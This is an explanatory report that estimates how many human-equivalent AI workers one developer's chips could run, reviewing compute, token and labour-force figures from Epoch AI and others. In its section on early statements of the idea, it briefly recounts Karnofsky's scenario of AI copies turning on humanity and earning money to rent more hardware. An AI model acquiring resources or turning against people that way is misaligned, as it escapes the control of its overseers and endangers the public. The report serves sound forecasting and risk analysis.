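# Could one AI developer control an AI workforce larger than the human labour force?

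## What the claim says and the quantities behind it

An AI developer is a company that trains its own AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Once it has trained a model, it can run many copies at the same time. The number of copies depends mostly on how many chips the company has and how much computing each copy uses. Stocks of chips are growing fast, and a given piece of work is taking less computing over time. The claim is that if both trends continue, a single developer could, perhaps by about 2030, have an AI workforce that does more work than all human workers put together.

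The reasoning starts from a difference between people and chips. Nobody can double the human population in a year, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out, but companies can double the number of AI chips. OpenAI's spending on computing went from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the total workforce could therefore grow many times faster than it does now. Epoch AI makes this argument about the economy as a whole, where many companies would own the chips. The claim about a single developer is harder to satisfy, and five conditions have to hold together for it to come true:

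1. One developer has enough chips, whether it owns them or rents them.
2. Running the AI is cheap enough, in computing per hour of useful work, for those chips to supply billions of workers' worth.
3. The AI can replace human work across most of what people do for pay, and not only in programming or customer service.
4. There is work for it to do, which takes buyers, data, laboratories and machines as well as ideas.
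5. One developer controls the workforce. A company that sells access to its model runs the copies, but its customers decide what many of them do, and whether that amounts to control depends on what one means by the word.

Most published estimates only calculate a number of workers from chips and running costs. The claim can be false even if that number is enormous. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is 7 million "digital workers", but Epoch warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because its models cannot yet do everything those employees do.

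### How many human workers there are

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, publishes the standard world figures. Its *Employment and Social Trends 2026*, as reported by the UN's news service (Lennon, 2026), projects that 186 million people will be unemployed this year, or about 4.9 per cent of the labour force. Dividing 186 million by 4.9 per cent gives a world labour force of about 3.8 billion, and subtracting the unemployed leaves about 3.6 billion people in work. People often quote the two totals interchangeably, but 3.6 billion is the better number to compare with an AI workforce because the claim is about work done.

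Even the labour force total leaves out a good deal of human labour. The World Bank's definition, which DataHub's *Labor force, total* reproduces, covers people aged 15 and over who supply labour to produce goods and services, including job seekers. National counts often omit unpaid workers, family workers and students, and some countries leave out members of the armed forces. A parent at home or a daughter working on the family farm may therefore do a full day's work and not be counted.

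The United States has a labour force of roughly 170 million, less than a twentieth of the world's. About 135 million Americans worked full time in 2024. An AI workforce of that size would be startling for one company to have, but it would fall far short of the claim as stated.

Knowledge workers are people who work mainly with information and could in principle do most of their job through a computer. Their number falls between the American and world figures. Present AI systems have no bodies, so these are the workers they could most directly replace. No statistical agency counts knowledge workers. People commonly use a round figure of one billion worldwide, a little over a quarter of everyone in work, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, depending on whether one includes clerks, teachers and nurses.

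That gives three thresholds: 170 million for the US labour force, about 1 billion for the world's knowledge workers, and 3.6 billion for everyone in work. The highest is about 21 times the lowest. Estimates of AI workforces are uncertain by a much larger factor. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of 750, so OpenAI's AI workforce in 2025 could already have been larger than the US labour force or only a small fraction of it.

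### Training, inference and the units of computing

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training means setting those numbers by passing huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting them after each pass. A developer does this for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. The same chips can usually do either job.

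Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. To produce one token, chips carry out roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts usually convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that would provide the same computing power.

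Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in about September 2025 illustrates the calculation. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's total stock of chips at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with about 44 per cent, or 480,000, used for inference. It assumed that chips doing inference achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of the manufacturer's rated speed, so those 480,000 could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, used between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that makes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, and much of that range comes from uncertainty about the model's size.

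Converting tokens into workers also requires a judgement about how many tokens equal a day of human work, and this is the most contestable step.

### Three meanings of "larger"

Even if we knew exactly what a developer's chips can run, it would be unclear whether its AI workforce was "larger" than a human one. Size could mean the number of copies running at once, the hours of human-equivalent work they do, or the value of what they produce.

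A concurrent agent, meaning one copy of a model running on a task, works very differently from an employee. It can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. It may also think faster or slower than a person, and developers have some control over its speed. As an illustration, we can compare a hypothetical town with 1,000 human workers to two hypothetical AI fleets. Fleet A does routine paperwork at human speed. Fleet B works on difficult engineering problems, where its output is valuable, but at a tenth of a human engineer's pace.

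| | Town | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or copies | 1,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Hours a year each | 2,000 | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Speed relative to a human | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Human-equivalent hours a year | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Value of an hour's work | $50 | $10 | $150 |
| Value of a year's output | $100 million | $26 million | $158 million |

Fleet A has fewer members than the town, works more hours and produces about a quarter as much value. Fleet B has more members than the town, works fewer hours and produces more value.

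Value is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because it depends on whose prices one uses. Epoch AI gives the example of an hour's debugging, for which a software engineer might earn $50 to $100, while GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 when it can do the task. The same work is therefore worth five to a hundred times more at the engineer's wage than at the AI's price. If AI did a great deal of such work, the market price would probably fall towards the AI's price, so even a workforce that supplied a vast number of hours could account for a modest share of the national accounts.

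The most natural reading of the claim compares hours of work, so one AI worker is the amount of AI output equal to what one human does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. Each concurrent agent that runs nonstop at human speed counts as three AI workers on a working day, or about 4.4 averaged over a year, because humans take weekends and holidays off. The restriction to tasks the AI can do matters a great deal, since a developer could have a billion AI workers by this definition even if they could only translate documents.

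### Early statements of the idea

Writers on AI risk were making versions of this calculation before ChatGPT existed. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, gave one by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain among other yardsticks to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would take. Karnofsky supposed that such a system arrived around 2036, that training it took 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy took 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever built the system could use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number Karnofsky compared to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

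Karnofsky was counting copies. If each copy worked around the clock at human speed, 300 million of them would do as much work as about 1.3 billion full-time employees. That is past the threshold for knowledge workers and about a third of the threshold for all workers. Karnofsky expected the total to grow into "billions or more", because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies per chip. He was worried about AI systems turning on humanity of their own accord, rather than about a developer who kept control of them.

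A year later, the machine learning researcher Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, extended measured trends to forecast the language models of 2030. He explained that a developer ends up with so many copies because training a model means running it a huge number of times, and the chips are still there when training ends. The computing that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have run it for 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. If people think at about 380 words a minute, that is roughly 3,400 years of human thinking. For a 2030 model, Steinhardt forecast 1.8 million years of work (range 400,000 to 10 million). He also expected each copy to work at five times human speed (range 0.5 to 20), so 1.8 million copies would finish that work in 2.4 months.

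Steinhardt added that a developer can trade copies for speed. Under his rule, a single copy running k² times faster can replace k³ copies, but total output falls k-fold. With k at 5, his 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed would become 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. (Steinhardt wrote that a developer could run a fifth as many copies, or 360,000, at that speed, which does not fit the rule.) On the same chips, the number of copies would fall by more than 99 per cent and the hours of work by 80 per cent. He also named three obstacles to using such a workforce: its skills would differ from a person's, real experiments cost money and take time, and it would have a limited ability to work for long without supervision.

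Rose Hadshar (2024), in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, estimated that it would take around 40 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, to match Steinhardt's forecast of AI doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. That is more than all the software engineers in the world, which she put at 30 million, and a little less than the labour force of Germany. Hadshar stated that on this forecast AI would not be doing more work than humanity combined.

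In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, brought the idea to a much wider audience with a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. The second part, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is about AI research rather than the whole economy. In it he argued that by 2027 a leading laboratory might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, day and night. His calculation, given in a footnote, starts with tens of millions of A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, each renting for about a dollar an hour. A dollar bought 33,000 tokens at OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so the chips would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gave close to 200 million researchers. Setting aside half the chips for experiments left about 100 million.

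Two of these inputs are somewhat doubtful. Aschenbrenner assumed that the price of a token from the best models would stay roughly flat as the models improved. Steinhardt's rate for human thought works out at about 500 tokens a minute, and Aschenbrenner's is about a fifth of that. At Steinhardt's rate, the same chips and model would yield 20 million researchers instead of 100 million. Aschenbrenner wrote that the exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible.

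The best-known phrase for the idea, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", came that October from *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei used it to sum up what he called "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The resources used to train it would be enough to run millions of copies by about 2027, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei also wrote more than Karnofsky had about what would slow such a country down, including the pace at which cells grow, missing data, and laws and habits that change slowly. He compared intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use without planes.

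By January 2026, Amodei was asking readers, in a new essay titled *The Adolescence of Technology*, to picture a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and he still expected computing clusters to run millions of copies by about 2027 (Fortune, 2026). As a headcount, 50 million is less than a third of the US labour force. If each is a copy that works without stopping at 10 times human speed, the lower speed in the earlier essay, together they would do the hours of about 2.2 billion employees. At 100 times human speed, the figure would be 22 billion, six times the number of people now in work. Amodei based that range of speeds on how quickly models read and write a page of text, not on how quickly they finish a job.

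## How AI workers are counted from chips and tokens

The usual way to count AI workers is to estimate how many tokens a developer's chips can produce in a day, then divide by the number of tokens that match a day of human work:

AI workers = (FLOP per day for inference × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token) ÷ tokens per human working day

FLOP per day is the rated speed of the developer's inference chips multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is usually low, because chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. FLOP per token is about twice the number of parameters the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters may need no more arithmetic per token than a much smaller one that uses all of its parameters.

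A developer knows these three inputs quite precisely, though outsiders have to guess them. Nobody can look up how many tokens a model needs to do a human's day of work, because that depends on the task, how efficiently the model does it, and whose day of work it has to match.

Because the formula contains only multiplication and division, if any input is off by a factor of two, so is the count. If a developer halves the FLOP its model uses per token, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers.

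### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI comes from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They assigned 480,000 H100-equivalents to inference, which could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day at the H100's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. They put usable compute at 10²⁵ FLOP a day, which implies a utilisation of roughly 12 per cent, towards the lower end of their range.

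Epoch AI's resulting range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day mainly reflects uncertainty about the model's size, and the full uncertainty is wider. On the same chips, a large model at 5 per cent utilisation would produce about 7 trillion tokens a day, and a small one at 30 per cent about 250 trillion.

Epoch AI therefore checked the figure against actual usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, and at that rate of growth they would be sending about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message accounts for 4,000 tokens, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. A mixture of the two calculations has a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

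The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two calculations share few inputs, but it is not a strong check. The average of 4,000 tokens is an assumption, and the number of messages reflects how much work OpenAI's chips did in 2025, whereas the claim about an AI workforce is about how much they could do. Epoch AI also compares its figure to the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. That total may well include text the models read as well as text they wrote, in which case the two figures are not quite comparable.

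Epoch AI tried two ways of converting tokens into workers. One uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI put at 380 words a minute, the rate Steinhardt had used. Over eight hours, that comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That conversion treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought, and there is no particular reason to believe it is. The other conversion is based on how many tokens the model needs to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and run models on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. It would use 0.8 to 8 million tokens on an eight-hour day of such tasks, so 19 trillion tokens a day would supply between 2.4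 million and 24 million workers.

The two conversions count different numbers of tokens as an hour of human work. A person thinks roughly 30,000 tokens' worth of words in an hour, while GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens to do an hour's programming. For some other tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would think in the time the job takes. Epoch AI therefore combined the two conversions, which gave its median of 7 million workers and the wide interval around it.

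The median is much closer to the METR conversion than to the one based on thinking speed. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 7 million workers gives 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, which is near the middle of METR's range on a logarithmic scale and 11 times the thinking-speed figure. Thinking speed mostly affects the top of the interval, where 300 million workers corresponds to about 70 trillion tokens a day at 240,000 tokens each. Dropping the comparison between tokens and thoughts would therefore change the central estimate little but remove most of the very large estimates.

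### Does an eight-hour benchmark run equal a day's work?

A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes academics as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They assumed that OpenAI had a capacity of 10¹³ tokens a day and that a researcher's daily work was equivalent to 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. Because the tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, they gave a range of 2 million to 200 million. In the main text they wrote only that a single developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions" of top researchers.

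The 500,000-token figure comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built to compare models with human experts. Chan and colleagues report that models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. The calculation assumes that such a run produces as much as a researcher does in eight hours, which is doubtful for several reasons.

The eight hours measure elapsed time, not how much work the model finished. In that time, an agent might do what takes a person two hours, or twenty, with much the same token count. Generating 500,000 tokens in eight hours works out to about 17 tokens a second, which is slower than commercial models usually write, so the models presumably spent much of the time waiting for experiments to run, or stopped early.

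Failed runs also use tokens. If only one run in four yields something a research team would accept, a finished day of work takes 2 million tokens, and the 20 million researchers become 5 million. Someone also has to check which runs were good. If a person needed half an hour to check each of 20 million daily runs, the checking would take 1.25 million people working full time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers together employ roughly 10,000 people. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but their tokens would come out of the same total.

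Some evidence suggests that benchmark results overstate how much work AI models can finish. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks can fail to raise productivity in real settings. They cite a study in which software maintainers would have rejected much of the code that passed a popular programming benchmark's tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Neither result provides a number to divide the count by, but both suggest that the correction is more than a few per cent for today's models.

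Chan and colleagues partly answer this, because their estimate applies only once AI systems are as good at research as human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems. By assumption, such systems would fail much less often. But the 500,000-token figure comes from models that were not expert-level researchers, and we do not know how many tokens an expert-level system would need. It might think for much longer before acting, or it might avoid the false starts that make present agents use so many tokens. A factor of ten either way is a fair allowance for this, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that running costs stay close to today's.

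With the supply held at 19 trillion tokens a day, the choice of conversion alone moves the count a very long way:

| Tokens per human working day | Basis | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | Aschenbrenner's rate for human thought | 400 million |
| 240,000 | Epoch AI's rate for human thought | 80 million |
| 500,000 | Chan and colleagues, central figure | 38 million |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, fewest tokens | 24 million |
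| 5 million | Chan and colleagues, highest figure | 3.8 million |
| 8 million | METR tasks, most tokens | 2.4 million |

### Counting from the brain and from the training run

Some older estimates divide a developer's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. Researchers often put the brain's computing power at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to a little over 100,000 brains.

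Epoch AI describes the figure of 100,000 brains as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million workers is only 60 to 70 times as large. The subtitle of Denain and colleagues' post mentions "tens of millions" of workers, so the 500 may be left over from a draft with a higher median. The gap is smaller still because the brains would run day and night. They would do the work of about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which is a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

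Most of the remaining gap comes from how little computing a language model uses. A model writing 240,000 tokens in eight hours writes about 8 tokens a second. At GPT-5's estimated size, that takes 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, several hundred times less than the figure for the brain. The brain's figure is uncertain, and Karnofsky used 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would multiply the brain-based count by ten. More importantly, there is no known reason an AI system should need as much computing as a brain to do the same job. The brain comparison made sense when no AI could do an hour of skilled work, but token counts from real tasks are now better evidence.

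Another method, used by both Karnofsky and Steinhardt, estimates how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it. For a model that learned mainly by reading text, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. The chips can therefore write three tokens in the time they took to train on one, whatever the model's size. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its chips could have written 900 billion in the same time, which is the figure Steinhardt gave.

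Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. The same chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens every 100 days, or 450 billion a day. That is equivalent to 1.9 million workers at Epoch AI's rate for human thought, and between 56,000 and 560,000 at the rates from METR's tasks. These figures are probably too high for those chips, since training usually achieves better utilisation than inference. But they are too low for a large developer's whole AI workforce, because the developer has many chips besides the ones that trained its latest model.

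The shortcut also works less well for recent models. Developers now use a good deal of computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. One can still divide the total training FLOP by the FLOP per token, but the number of tokens in the training text no longer gives the same result.

### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

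Memory is often scarcer than arithmetic for agents that work on long tasks, but all of these methods treat arithmetic as the scarce resource. A model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Each agent needs its own cache, which grows with the agent's context, the text it is working from. The coding sessions in *AA-AgentPerf*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark for AI hardware, grow past 100,000 tokens.

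The number of agents a chip has room for depends on how long their contexts are. As a rough example, take a chip with 300 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 8 terabytes a second, close to the specification of Nvidia's GB300. Suppose the chip's share of the model takes up 20 gigabytes, and each agent has a context of 100,000 tokens at 100 kilobytes a token, or 10 gigabytes. The chip then has room for 28 agents. If each agent had a context of a million tokens, it would have room for two.

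Memory also limits speed. In a conventional model, the chip has to read the model and the agent's whole cache to write each new token. Reading all 300 gigabytes takes about 0.04 seconds, so each of the 28 agents can write at most 27 tokens a second, and the whole chip about 750. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is about 3 per cent of the chip's rated 8-bit speed. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in a note to its estimate for OpenAI, where long contexts would show up as lower utilisation. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that chips often reach neither their arithmetic limit nor their bandwidth limit, because they run out of memory for more agents first.

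Steinhardt's trade-off between the number of copies and their speed also applies here. With 7 agents on the chip instead of 28, each could write 89 tokens a second, and total output would fall by only a sixth. vLLM (2026), which develops software for running language models, describes this as a trade-off between cost and latency.

Measuring how many agents AI chips can run gives quite different results depending on whether one counts memory or arithmetic. Li found that the chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The index Li used assumes that an agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process at each request, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On that workload, a GB300 can do eight times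 as much as an H200, a slightly older Nvidia chip. But these figures are modelled, and when Epoch AI checked them with an open-weight model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

### Epoch AI's count of agents worldwide

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (October 2026) estimated how many agents the world's chips could run, starting from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. This is the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. It is a sensible starting point because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of it by value in 2025.

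Li and Bye converted the memory into GB300-equivalent chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. The result was 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, a range that appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, which is about 11 to 58 times as many.

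These numbers are for the whole world's supply, which no single developer has. They also describe what the memory could support if all of it ran agents, leaving none for training or experiments. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could hold up some of the chips. A developer that had a tenth of the total and used it all for frontier agents could run 3 to 17 million of them.

### From agents to workers

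An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as someone with a forty-hour week. (The earlier factor of 4.4 also allows for human holidays.) Li and Bye use the 4.2 ratio to convert their frontier agents into the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the 1.9 billion cheaper agents into 8 billion. The cheaper agents would therefore work more than twice as many hours as all the people now employed.

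Epoch AI's count of 7 million and Chan and colleagues' count of 20 million both divide a full 24 hours of tokens by an eight-hour day, so they already include work done at night. Applying the factor of 4.2 to either would count that work twice. The only adjustment left is for weekends, which would raise 7 million to about 10 million forty-hour workers.

Multiplying by 4.2 also assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. An agent on the example chip, writing 27 tokens a second around the clock, produces 2.3 million tokens a day. That is equivalent to nearly 10 workers at Epoch AI's rate for human thought, about 3 at the lowest token use on METR's tasks, and less than a third of one at the highest. The range of 33 to 171 million is much narrower than the 750-fold range for OpenAI partly because it is based on the hours agents run, without accounting for how much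 work they do in that time.

Speed can also raise the count. In the scenario in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Running around the clock, those copies would do as much thinking as 210 million people working forty-hour weeks. Fast copies are also better than a larger number of slower ones at work where each step depends on the last.

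Many agents also spend part of their time idle. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reserves the term "digital employee" for a system that can take a rough instruction and keep working until the job is done, and notes that in ordinary use an AI mostly waits for the next human command. An agent that waits half the time works as many hours as 2.1 people, rather than 4.2, although the operator may be able to run another agent on the chip during the wait.

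### Which input matters most

For Epoch AI's estimate, we can compare how far each input could move the answer by itself:

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total chips, in H100-equivalents | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 1.75 |
| Utilisation | 5 to 30 per cent | 6 |
| Parameters used per token | 50 to 300 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

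If the inputs are independent and their ranges are about equally generous, the number of tokens per working day accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the worker count. The true share is probably higher, because utilisation and model size affect the count only through the total number of tokens produced a day, and ChatGPT's message figures give some independent evidence about that total. Including the lowest figure from Chan and colleagues, 50,000 tokens, would widen the range for tokens per working day to a factor of 160.

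OpenAI could settle the first three rows by publishing figures it already has. Settling the last would require recording the tokens that agents use on a large sample of real jobs, including failed attempts, and comparing them with the hours people take to do the same jobs to the same standard. Until then, even someone who knew that OpenAI's chips could produce exactly 19 trillion tokens a day could use Epoch AI's conversions to get anything from 2.4 million to 80 million workers.

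## How much computing power one developer has

Epoch AI's count of 7 million AI workers began with OpenAI's chips in about September 2025. Its later estimates are higher, and they cover four other developers as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, counting the chips a developer rents from cloud companies as well as any it owns:

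| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent interval | Share of chips running worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11 to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10 to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7 to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6 to 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 to 5% |

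The shares are each median divided by 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number running worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Sales were growing so fast that a one-quarter delay leaves only 16 million running, and a two-quarter delay leaves 12 million. The five developers together were probably using less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest probably ran things like image and biology models, smaller developers' language models, and the systems that pick posts and advertisements on social media.

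### How reliable the estimates are

The figure for OpenAI has the best support, because OpenAI has disclosed how much electric power its computing uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added the same mix of models each year as Nvidia sold, because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, and divided the power by what each model draws (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is very close to the power-based estimate. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 GW also covers cooling and other systems around the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives this a 10 per cent chance, and if it is true, the figure falls to just over 1 million.

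Anthropic has not disclosed its power use, so the estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's own total. A rival's memo is not an ideal source, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025. The two figures are perhaps consistent, because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

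Google and Meta have very large stocks of chips, but it is hard to know how much of that computing their AI laboratories get. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. About half of its AI computing went to its cloud business, and some of the rest went to search and advertising. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind got 46 per cent of the total, with a range of 32 to 67 per cent. Google could therefore roughly double DeepMind's computing without buying more chips, if it were willing to turn away cloud customers and take chips from its main business, whereas OpenAI has no such reserve. Meta's laboratory probably got about half of the computing Meta had running.

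SpaceXAI's chips are the easiest to count because most of them are at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's documentation gives the company 635,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the announcement did. In May 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole of the older site to Anthropic. The rent for that site and part of the newer one comes to $15 billion a year. That single contract moved about 280,000 H100-equivalents from one frontier developer to another, so a ranking from the end of 2025 may already be out of date.

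All of these stocks have grown since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If its stock of computing power also tripled, it would end the year with about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the stock is more likely to quadruple, to about 7 million, because each dollar buys more computing every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

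### Why a growing share cannot last

A developer's stock of chips can grow because the world has more chips or because the developer has a larger share of them. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The difference came from OpenAI's rising share, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Suppose the world has 16 million H100-equivalents running and one developer has 10 per cent of them, which is close to OpenAI's position at the end of 2025. If the developer's stock quadruples every year while the world's triples, its share goes up by a third each year:

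| Years later | World stock (millions) | Developer's stock (millions) | Developer's share | Part of the year's new chips it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.6 | 10% | |
| 1 | 48 | 6.4 | 13% | 15% |
| 2 | 144 | 26 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 432 | 102 | 24% | 27% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 410 | 32% | 36% |
| 5 | 3,888 | 1,638 | 42% | 47% |

At these rates, the developer always needs a share of new chips one and a half times its share of existing ones. When its share of existing chips reaches two thirds, after about six and a half years, it needs every new chip in the world. After that, its growth slows towards the world's threefold rate, even if it gets every new chip.

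The ceiling could matter before 2030 because other developers want to grow too, even though one developer alone would not reach it until six and a half years after the end of 2025. If four developers each start with 10 per cent of the world's chips and try to quadruple their computing power every year, together they need 60 per cent of the new chips in the first year, 80 per cent in the second and 107 per cent in the third. In Epoch AI's own illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent and grow at these same rates. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 per cent of the world's chips within five.

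The developer would also reach the ceiling sooner if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly, which it probably will. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but its *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate tends to move towards that of sales. If the stock grew 2.6 times a year instead of three, the developer in the example would need every new chip after a little under four years.

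A developer with 10 per cent of the world's chips can increase its computing power at most tenfold by taking a larger share. If chip production triples the world's stock every year, the developer can gain as much in just over two years by keeping the same share. For a forecast to 2030, the growth of chip production therefore matters more than which developer is ahead, although a developer whose share rose from 10 to 30 per cent would still have three times the AI workforce it would otherwise have had.

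### How developers divide their chips

A developer uses only some of its chips to run finished models, which is called inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and development, or close to 900,000 H100-equivalents for each. Research and development includes the final training runs for the models a company releases, but most of it is usually smaller runs and tests that help researchers decide how to build the next model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's chips were doing neither inference nor training runs, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Anthropic also spent most of its computing money on research and training in 2025.

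A developer could in principle stop everything else and run its own agents on all its chips. If its agents already used half the chips, this would double the number it could run. That gain is small compared with the 33-fold uncertainty in how many tokens a day's work takes.

Taking chips away from customers would also be expensive, because those chips earn the money that pays for the others. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on multi-year contracts, so it would lose the income and still owe the rent. Chips used for experiments would be hard to reassign if the agents were doing AI research, because the agents would need them to test their ideas. The chips in a final training run are probably the easiest to switch, though the developer would have to either delay its next model or wait for the run to end.

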